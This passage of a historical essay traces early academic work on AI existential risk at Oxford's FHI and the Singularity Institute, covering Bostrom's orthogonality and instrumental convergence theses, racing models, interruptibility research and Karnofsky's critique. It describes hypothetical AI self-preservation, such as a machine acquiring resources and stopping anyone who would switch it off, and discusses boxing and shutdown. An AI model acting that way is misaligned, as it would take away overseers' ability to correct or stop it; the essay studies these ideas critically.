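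The limit does not cover catastrophes that people cause. Tegmark and Bostrom specifically excluded nuclear war and engineered diseases, because new technologies have no cosmic record. The longer version does list a hostile race of space-colonising robots among the possible dangers, but not robots built by humans. The useful part of the paper for AI risk was its warning that humanity's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, since nobody would have been left to report an extinction.

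### When the safety argument might be wrong

Risk specialists were also beginning to publish on extinction. In 2004 Risk Analysis, the journal of the Society for Risk Analysis, published Kent's criticism of the collider safety studies. In 2007 it published Jason Matheny's "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction", which argued that prevention could be cost-effective and used asteroids as its worked example. People who assess ordinary hazards could judge such papers by their usual standards.

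FHI's main contribution to this literature began as a talk at the July 2008 conference. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after seeing a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They pointed out that the report gives this probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The probability that the reader wants is

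P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first product covers the case in which the report is right, and the second the case in which it has a flaw.

Suppose the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is only one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about 1,001 in a billion, roughly a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

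This matters only for very small probabilities. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same correction would hardly alter it.

Ord and his colleagues thought one in a thousand was probably too low an estimate for the rate of serious mistakes. A study of biomedical papers had estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best. Retractions are a crude measure, since many flawed papers stay in print and physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers. Other evidence also suggested a higher rate. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the calculations, and a sample of papers in Nature and the British Medical Journal had errors in 11% of their statistical results.

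They also separated three places where an argument can fail: the general theory, the model that applies it to a case, and the calculation. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The scientists understood the physics but had left one reaction out of their model. Lord Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth was in the theory. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which the planet loses heat, before anyone knew that radioactivity helps keep it warm.

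The main test case was again the collider. One influential study had used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk from strange matter at Brookhaven below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it reports. Ord and colleagues also pointed to an actual flaw. The safety case ignored the problem of survivors, which Tegmark and Bostrom noticed only after the collider had run for five years. Ord and colleagues cited the Nature version of Tegmark and Bostrom's work, which had itself needed a correction.

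That example also shows the weakest point of the method. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the safety case, their bound on the risk was lower than the older study's. Finding a flaw in an argument for safety is different from finding danger, and the formula requires a value for P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and his colleagues admitted that people have "very little idea" what this value is, and chose one in a thousand for their example. If they had chosen one in a million, the total would have been two in a billion, which is twice the report's figure instead of a thousand times.

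They dealt with this by working out how low P(X | not A) would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. A disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine then about to start near Geneva, would kill 6.5 billion people. If society would tolerate an average of 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and the safety argument has one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, then P(X | not A) must be below 0.15%. They thought anyone who relied on so low a figure should give reasons for it. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative. They praised the latest safety study for offering three separate arguments, since all three would have to fail before the danger became real, but said the study should not be the last word.

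The Oxford Martin School's page for the paper by Ord and colleagues states the result more strongly, saying that they found the risks to be "larger than the official estimates". That follows from the formula if the official estimate is close to zero, but the wording makes a point about method sound like a finding about the collider. The Journal of Risk Research published the paper in March 2010, when the collider was already running. The Earth's survival since then is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom had given.

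Some people worried that the argument was too powerful. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, so by the same reasoning we might seem obliged to avoid doing anything. Ord and his colleagues answered that without any plausible mechanism, refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. Physicists had at least described how a collider might end the world. Ord and his colleagues also expected some readers to notice that their own paper might contain a mistake. They allowed a 90% chance that it did and that readers should believe the one-in-a-billion report, but the remaining 10% would still raise the estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times that figure.

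A referee could verify the formula and look up the error rates in an afternoon, but the choice of P(X | not A) would remain a matter of judgement, as the paper says. Lawyers have found the point useful. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at FHI's conference, described a black-hole disaster as less likely than one in 10⁴⁰, though no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

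Ord and his colleagues did not discuss AI, though they cited Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if people were unable to predict probabilities below one in a million. Their reasoning can be used against anyone who claims to have proved that AI is harmless, because doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate of risk. As they noted, it also lowers a very high one. If an argument puts the chance of disaster at 99%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is only 10%, the combined estimate is about 81%.

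People who think AI is dangerous seldom describe the danger as a one-in-a-billion chance. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings before it exploded in 1986. The paper defends acting on rough expert judgement when the stakes are high, and dismisses the worry about absurdly small probabilities because those claimed for AI are "very far from tiny". That may be so, but the dispute is then about whether the claimed probabilities are reliable, which the formula can't be used to settle.

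### Existential risk as a policy goal

Bostrom combined these lines of argument in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", which Global Policy published in 2013. According to its *Editorial Statement & Background*, the journal, based at Durham University, aims to inform senior policymakers as well as academics, and it has both a practitioner board and an academic one. Its readers were therefore more like the officials at the 2008 workshop than like the moral philosophers who read Utilitas.

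Bostrom replaced his 2002 categories, which included "bangs" and "whimpers", with plainer names: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. He also used a much lower estimate of how many people could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, 10¹⁶ more people will live. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. This estimate doesn't assume space settlement or simulated minds, but the argument still assumes that possible people count. Bostrom supported that premise with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than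 the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history.

The paper cites "Probing the Improbable" as a reason to distrust reassuring estimates. It also reports the 19% figure from FHI's survey in a note, with a warning that the respondents might not represent experts in general. Journal publication did not make the 2008 figure more reliable, but it gave later writers a more respectable source for it.

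Bostrom told policymakers that the largest existential risks come from future technologies, but AI was only one of several examples. In one case he imagined intelligent machines that replace people and build a rich civilisation but have no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy it. The example shows what could be lost but gives no reason to expect such machines. His practical advice was also general, suggesting that the most cost-effective step for the time being might be to fund more research on existential risks and how to reduce them. Officials could act on that advice, and FHI was one of the few places that could have used the funding.

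## Papers on machine intelligence, and the road to Superintelligence

When Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, he meant to give AI one chapter. According to Sandberg, the chapter soon got "out of hand", because machines that improve themselves raised many more questions than Bostrom had expected. He set the other chapters aside, and by 2014 the one on AI had become *Superintelligence*. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts, and its members turned some of the side questions into papers.

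FHI was also free to change direction. Its work on enhancement was ending, and from 2011 the School's programme on future technology paid for more researchers. Ough adds that AI research was coming out of a long slump. Even so, few mainstream thinkers expected fast progress, and FHI turned to AI before the advances in machine learning that later surprised even specialists.

### What Bostrom had published before

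Bostrom had written about machine intelligence since the 1990s, but mostly in places that few computer scientists read:

- "How Long Before Superintelligence?" came out in the International Journal of Futures Studies in 1998, and Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations reprinted it in 2006.
- "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom's 2003 conference paper about the paperclip machine, appeared again in 2006 in Review of Contemporary Philosophy.
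- "What is a Singleton?", about a world in which one agent makes all the most important decisions, also came out in Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations in 2006.
- "Quantity of Experience", on whether running the same conscious program twice doubles the experience, appeared in Minds and Machines in 2006 and had nothing to do with risk.

Two of the four were second printings, and neither journal that reprinted them ranks among the leading ones in philosophy.

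The oldest paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997), is mostly a forecast about hardware. Bostrom estimated that the human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second along each connection and 5 bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a much lower figure, 10¹⁴, from the computing power needed to imitate the retina. The fastest computer of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, computers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024.

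The hardware forecast held up well. A supercomputer passed Moravec's figure by 2005, and others passed 10¹⁷ in the late 2010s. But a fast computer also needs a program, and Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. In 2005 he noted that the hardware had arrived without any dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put the probability of it arriving by then below 50%.

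A philosophy journal reprinted *How Long Before Superintelligence?* in 2006, apparently without editing the forecast much. The publisher's abstract still puts the arrival of superintelligence in the first third of "the next century", which by then meant the 2100s.

### Chalmers and his critics

The most thorough academic work on the subject in these years came from outside FHI. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, published a long article on the intelligence explosion in the Journal of Consciousness Studies. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) observed that people had discussed the idea mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put academics off. He named FHI among the few exceptions. But an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit, the Singularity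 Institute's conference, had prompted him to work on the subject. FHI helped to organise his Oxford lecture on it, listed in the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010).

Chalmers wanted to lay the argument out so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong:

1. Within centuries, there will be a machine as intelligent as an average person.
2. Within decades of that, there will be a machine more intelligent than any person.
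3. Within further decades, there will be one that outclasses the cleverest people as they outclass mice.

Each step assumes that nothing prevents it, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. For the first step, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy it in software. He also argued that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. For the second, he argued that people can usually improve a method that works. He noticed that copying a brain is an exception, because a more accurate copy is not more intelligent.

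The third step relies most heavily on its assumptions. Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence brings at least an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor will be over a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no successor will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first machine. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he thought it more likely that people or machines would choose not to continue.

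The journal published 26 commentaries. In his reply, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors. About four pieces endorsed the idea that an intelligence explosion is likely, about eleven were sympathetic to it, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Only three of the seven dealt with his arguments in detail.

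One of those three was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who pointed out that a series of ever smaller improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument required every improvement to have at least a certain size. That is true of the argument as he wrote it, but McDermott doubted that such improvements would continue. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on this assumption. The symposium gave the subject well-known critics from a dozen fields, but it did little to resolve the weakest step in the argument.

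A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences put the difficulty better than most of the commentators. If people could train a "superteacher" who taught better than anyone alive, the teacher said, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and education would explode. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that human brains would eventually impose a limit. Machines may have more room to grow, but a machine that is 10% better may not design a successor that is 10% better either.

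Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, contributed a commentary that weakened the case for AI by questioning the argument from evolution. Intelligence may be so hard to evolve that it appears on almost no planets, yet every intelligent being will find itself on a planet where it did appear. Our existence is therefore little evidence of how hard the task is. Bostrom had used similar reasoning in his paper with Tegmark on the age of the Earth. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to an assumption that would rescue the argument from evolution, but he gave that argument only a secondary role and relied mainly on copying the brain.

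### Almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued against relying on a superintelligence to be wise enough to be harmless. The article appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a journal for philosophy, AI and cognitive science, and he thanked three anonymous referees. It contains two theses that have since become standard in the field.

He called the first the orthogonality thesis, after the geometrical term for lines at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point represents a possible machine. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. The argument runs as follows:

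1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters for what a machine can do, is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends.
2. A search for the best means can serve any end, just as the same navigation program can guide an ambulance or a getaway car.
3. Skill at this search does not by itself supply a particular end.
4. So more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

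Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple machine may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a machine whose urgent goal is to become stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

Chalmers had already raised a serious objection, though he was inclined to reject it. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality, then an intelligence explosion would also produce much greater morality, and we could expect superintelligent machines to be kind.

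Bostrom's reply relies on a narrow definition of "intelligence". He borrowed Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational, but such a man might still plan his appointments flawlessly. Similarly, even if moral truths exist, a machine might fail to grasp one, or lack whatever faculty would motivate it to act on one, and still be able to outmanoeuvre everyone.

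This is a good answer to Kant, but it establishes only a possibility, as a footnote in the article concedes. A critic can accept that a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of making paperclips and still doubt that anyone will build one. Bostrom said it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values, but gave hardly any evidence for this. Developers train today's language models on huge amounts of human writing and do not write down a single final goal, so a simple, inhuman goal is not obviously easier to give an AI.

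### The same means for different ends

If a machine could want almost anything, it might seem impossible to predict what it would do. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis says that some predictions are still possible:

1. An agent has a final goal that it can still advance in the future.
2. Certain things would help with almost any such goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources.
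3. The more intelligent the agent, the more likely it is to recognise this.
4. So agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue many of the same things along the way.

A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi therefore has a reason to acquire more computers and to stop anyone who might switch it off. Bostrom credited the idea to Stephen Omohundro, who had published it in 2008 as "basic drives". Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, file a tax return for the sake of other things they want, without feeling any drive to.

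He also described cases where the prediction fails. An agent might change its goals so that others would trust it, for instance by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake. More intelligence is also not always worth having. He gave the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain.

Bostrom argued that even a machine with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, might not stop once it had met it, as one might naturally expect. It could never be quite certain that it had made exactly 32. If it always chose the action with the highest expected success, and faced no penalty for using extra resources, it would keep checking its work forever and gather more resources to do so. The argument holds for that kind of machine, but not for one designed to stop when it is 99% sure.

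Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI known for his early work on nanotechnology, raised a deeper objection. According to Sandberg, Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) showed that many tasks do not need an agent with goals. Companies might instead build many AI services, each doing a particular job. If they did, the first premise would be false of most advanced AI, and the thesis would rarely apply.

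Chalmers had considered something similar in 2010. He agreed that a machine that answers questions and has no goals of its own looks safer, but thought the arrangement would be unstable because somebody would eventually build machines with goals. This reply is plausible, but it makes the dispute about what companies will want to make and sell, which neither philosopher was especially well placed to judge.

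Together, the two theses support the warning about testing in Yudkowsky's story of the machine that makes people smile, even if the machine understands what smiles mean. Bostrom imagined an AI that helps people as long as that is the best way to get more digits of pi, and gets rid of them as soon as that would produce more.

### A race between teams

The papers so far treat AI as a single machine with a single group of makers. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Shulman and FHI's Armstrong and Bostrom, presents a mathematical model of what happens when several groups compete. It first appeared as an FHI technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

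In the model, each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the model, the teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

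Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and *e* is 1. One team has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.2. If each team knows only its own capability, then under the formulas it chooses a safety level of half that capability. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

Now suppose both teams know both numbers. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.0, and the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.2. That team would prefer an almost 20% chance of success to losing, which it values at zero. To prevent this, the leader must cut its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead. This raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

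Those figures are for one pair of teams. The next table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities teams might have, calculated from the same formulas with µ set to 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 19% | 67% |
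| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and in these cases so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, ignorance also helps, because a team that knows nothing about its position cannot tell that it is weak and needs to gamble, or that a rival is close behind. But more openness can also reduce the risk. If µ is only 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 56% when two teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they know each other's as well. Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust that lowers enmity.

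The model assumes that precautions always slow development, that there is only one race and that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so none of these percentages is a forecast. It relies on earlier work, including Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, for the claim that such an AI would be dangerous. A referee could check whether the conclusions followed from the assumptions, and they do. They also give a clear reason, missing from Yudkowsky's account of well-meaning programmers, why careful people might build a dangerous machine.

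### The Oxford conferences

No academic AI researcher was on the programme of FHI's 2008 conference. That changed in January 2011 with the Winter Intelligence Conference, which Sandberg calls the institute's first conference explicitly about AI. Bostrom's colleagues circulated an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* there, and Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was then new, was one of the speakers. In December 2012, Oxford hosted the annual conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a person can, and FHI followed it with a meeting on the effects AGI would have.

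In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett took part. Sandberg gives much of the credit for these meetings to Vincent Müller, a philosopher who had joined through the programme on future technology.

Attending a conference does not imply agreement with its views. Dennett had been a mild sceptic in the symposium on Chalmers's article, where he said that people should worry about their dependence on the internet instead. Researchers who go to AGI conferences also tend to believe in AGI already, which matters because Müller and Bostrom recruited people at such meetings for a survey on the future of AI. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 answered. Participants in the 2012 AGI conference put the chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly,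 as an existential catastrophe, at 24% on average. Among the hundred most cited authors in AI, the 29 who replied gave an average of 8%. Even the lower figure is far from negligible, but the views of the other 71 are unknown.

### The book and its readers

In *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, Bostrom placed the two theses from 2012 in the middle of a much longer argument about how superintelligence might arrive and whether anyone could control it. He proposed that a machine's rate of improvement equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If the machine supplies most of the effort and the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises quickly, growth slows. This is a clearer way to state the disagreement than Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, but it did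 not settle how fast a real machine would improve, because nobody could measure the difficulty in advance.

Bostrom then sorted safeguards into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its goals. Sealing the computer is a safeguard of the first kind. Chalmers had concluded that a perfect seal is pointless, because the machine is useful only if people can at least look at it, and whatever they see can influence them. Bostrom likewise regarded such limits as temporary and put more weight on the machine's goals.

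In approving *Superintelligence*, Oxford University Press vouched for Bostrom's competence but not for his forecast, and he warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. The chapter on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses was probably the best checked, since referees at *Minds and Machines* had already read most of its argument.

*Superintelligence* reached more people than any earlier work from FHI and became a New York Times bestseller. Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public. Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator and would later lead OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. None of these influential readers was a specialist who had tested the argument. Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers, reportedly considered it a "work of importance", though he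 was also a friendly reader, since Bostrom had lodged in his house.

AI researchers were more divided. Russell took the problem seriously and later worked on it. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought it was too early, but Bostrom could answer that the problem may need decades of work before a superintelligent machine exists. Sandberg acknowledges that others doubted there was any real science in AI safety.

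A critic quoted in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, said that the subject was really about religion, much as Rayner had suggested at the 2008 conference. The profile also says that the argument had taken place on blogs and in the popular press, outside peer-reviewed journals, so that each side was caricatured. This overlooks the symposium on Chalmers and the papers in Minds and Machines, but it fairly describes how most people encountered the argument after the book came out.

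### Whether philosophers were the right referees

A computer scientist could object that philosophers were the wrong referees even for the papers that were refereed. The objection is weaker for conceptual questions, such as whether a clever planner could have a foolish goal, which philosophers are good at judging. It is stronger for questions such as whether companies will build planners with fixed goals, or how fast a program could improve itself, because the answers depend on facts about software that philosophy referees have no special means of checking. The 2012 article deals mainly with conceptual questions, but readers who were alarmed by *Superintelligence* usually had to accept claims about software too.

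FHI responded by starting to publish where AI researchers publish. Sandberg says its members did so partly because the practitioners were sceptical and partly out of real interest, and he believes it helped make AI safety a credible technical field.

The work on switching machines off shows how the questions changed. If the convergence thesis is right, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. In a 2010 technical report, Armstrong proposed adjusting a machine's goal so that it would gain nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. In 2015 he, Yudkowsky and two others wrote a paper for a workshop at a major AI conference on the wider problem of making machines accept correction. The next year he and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published "Safely Interruptible Agents" at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

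Orseau and Armstrong considered a program that learns from rewards and that people sometimes interrupt. If people often stop it on its way to a reward, it may learn to avoid the places where they do so. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a common method called Q-learning avoids this problem because it evaluates an action by the best that could follow. Another method, Sarsa, learns from what the program actually did next, so it needs a small change. Referees could check the proofs without an opinion on superintelligence, so their approval was not evidence that superintelligence was likely.

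Unlike Bostrom's arguments, some of the later work could be tested by experiment. In 2017 Owain Evans of FHI and three colleagues had a person watch a program learn to play Atari games and block any disastrous moves. A second program learned to do the blocking and then took over from the person. It prevented every disaster in the simpler games and most of them in Road Runner, where the first program kept finding disastrous moves that the second had not learned to recognise.

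## The Singularity Institute's attempt to gain credibility from outside a university

The Singularity Institute made much the same case about AI as FHI and had about as many staff, but it was not part of a university. Comparing the two is therefore the best available way to judge what Oxford contributed. The comparison is far from perfect, because the two groups hired different kinds of people, wrote in different formats and often helped each other.

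### A charity with a few large donors

Yudkowsky started the institute in 2000, when he was twenty, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. At first they wanted to bring about superintelligence sooner. Within a year or so, Yudkowsky was writing mainly about how to make it safe.

The institute stayed very small for years, according to *SIAI* (2011), a study of its tax filings that a prospective donor posted on LessWrong. It had about $32,000 at the end of 2004. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and by salary from 2006. Fundraising then improved, and in 2007 three donors gave a total of $323,000, including $125,000 from PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Revenue was $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009, compared with an estimated $711,000 for FHI in the year to September 2009. Neither group was rich, and both depended on a few wealthy people.

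The institute's best-known event was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference for the general public. The institute held the first one at Stanford in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It began charging for admission in 2008 and made a surplus in 2010. The summit allowed the institute to attract well-known speakers, but speaking there did not commit them to anything further.

In 2009 two former employees stole $118,803 from the Singularity Institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Universities suffer thefts too, but their finance offices watch the accounts of small research groups. FHI's staff had reason to complain about the share of their grants that Oxford kept, though some of that money presumably paid for this protection.

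### Sotala's count

Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* compares what the two groups produced in those years. He took FHI's figures from FHI's own report on its achievements. The Singularity Institute had no such report, so he gathered its figures mostly from its blog. He left out fundraising and hiring.

| 2008 to 2010 | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles, plus 34 book chapters | 15, including talks and working papers |
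| Citations to those articles or papers | 59 | 1 |
| Lectures and conference talks | 95 | Not counted, but apparently far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 | Not counted, but apparently far fewer |
| Groups or events that received policy advice | 23 | None listed |
| Events organised | 3 academic meetings | A Singularity Summit every year, among others |
| Online readership | None listed | Over a million visitors to LessWrong |

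Sotala thought FHI's record was "a lot more impressive overall", though he noted that FHI concentrated less on AI. He had wondered whether this was because FHI had more money, but its income was at most about 1.7 times the Singularity Institute's, which can't account for FHI having 59 citations and the Singularity Institute having one.

We can infer little about AI risk from this gap, however. The paper on cognitive enhancement had 39 citations and "Probing the Improbable" had five, but neither is about AI. FHI's other 20 articles had 15 citations in total, less than one each on average, and it's very unlikely that all 20 were about AI. Sotala also found 15 citations to FHI's 2008 report on copying a human brain in software. That report is closer to the subject, but it was an in-house technical report, the same format the Singularity Institute used.

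The institute's only cited paper was "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence", whose title sums up a point that Bostrom developed two years later as the orthogonality thesis. Hardly any academics were citing either group on AI yet.

The count also seems to miss the work on AI that academics were most likely to know. Sotala found a total of one citation to the works on the institute's list, but the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook had already cited one of Yudkowsky's two chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, so those chapters were probably not on the list. FHI's list of highlighted books also left out *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It included only the hardback and paperback of *Human Enhancement* and a paperback of Bostrom's earlier *Anthropic Bias*.

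Most of what the institute wrote was not in academic papers. Yudkowsky had spent much of the period on the "Sequences", about a million words of online essays on how to reason well. Sotala suspected that the essays might have had more influence than both groups' papers combined, but he could not think of a way to measure it. LessWrong's million visitors are not enough to establish this, since many may have left after one page. One of Sotala's readers pointed out that a scholar can cite a paper and still be taken seriously, but added that people may overrate citations because they are easier to count than converts.

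FHI's lead was clearest when outsiders sought expert advice. The World Economic Forum, the British Home Office and a research agency of the American intelligence services all took its advice. The Oxford affiliation probably explains at least part of this, because an official can easily defend inviting an Oxford philosopher to speak about the future, even without having read his papers. But Sotala did not record what the advice or the lectures were about, and Bostrom and Sandberg were also in demand as experts on enhancement.

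### What GiveWell asked for

The nonprofit GiveWell examined the institute more closely. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with good evidence of their results, and some of its followers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on the GiveWell (2010) blog that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He said he was open to changing his mind and would attend that year's Summit.

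In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. His notes show that he already agreed that an AI with the wrong goals could end humanity and that a safe one would be enormously valuable, but he doubted that these people could do anything about it. He knew too little about AI to judge their work directly, so he looked at how better-informed people had reacted to it and found that most of them ignored it.

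He therefore asked for achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications and commercial products. He didn't think the institute's mission strictly required any of these, but he reasoned that a group with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into results that outsiders recognise, and that trying to do so would be a useful test.

The staff replied that they had already set themselves this test. They were trying to publish in traditional academic journals and to gain "more prestigious affiliations". Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were looking for academic outlets "wherever they might fit", and a colleague had submitted a paper to a Google-hosted conference on general AI. Eleven years after its founding, the institute was seeking the kind of recognition that FHI had partly received with its first grant.

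Affiliation with Oxford would have met only some of Karnofsky's doubts. He remarked that the Singularity Institute's publications were in philosophy, which he considered of "questionable relevance", and most of FHI's papers were in philosophy too. He would have preferred software for recognising speech or translating languages. The institute's staff answered that any real insight into general AI might help somebody build a dangerous one, so publishing it could defeat their purpose. That may have been prudent, but it meant that the institute might withhold the results that would best show its competence. Karnofsky thought the institute could find harmless applications, and neither side took the argument further.

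They also told Karnofsky about their supporters. In the past year, Thiel had given $250,000 out of a total of $500,000 to $700,000. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around San Francisco Bay looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas and had not found one. Karnofsky thought talking with Tallinn might change his mind. Unlike an affiliation or a donation, Tallinn's search was an attempt to find out whether the argument was wrong, although its value depends heavily on whom he asked.

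### The critique of 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. He posted it on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it, and showed a draft to Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director. By then he had spoken to many people on both sides and was more confident in his own judgement of the argument. He thought donors would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding their money.

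Karnofsky first attacked the plan to build a safe superintelligence. Even if a team designed an AI with a goal it believed to be good, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check its proof that the AI was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The proof might contain a mistake, the team might have defined "safe" wrongly, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world, and nobody could test for these errors before switching it on.

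He thought there was a safer alternative, which he explained with the example of Google Maps. A program of this kind works in two steps:

1. It calculates which action would best achieve some result, given the data it has.
2. It shows the user that action and the reasons for it.

Karnofsky called this a "tool". An "agent" takes the same first step but then carries out the action itself. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the dangerous second one, and they could even use a very intelligent tool to work out how to build a safe agent. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on this possibility.

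One of the institute's papers referred readers to a 2012 article in *Minds and Machines* by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, all of FHI, about AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky found that this article also assumed such a machine would be an "agent trapped in a box". So on the point that troubled him most, he found refereed work from Oxford no more satisfying than the institute's own.

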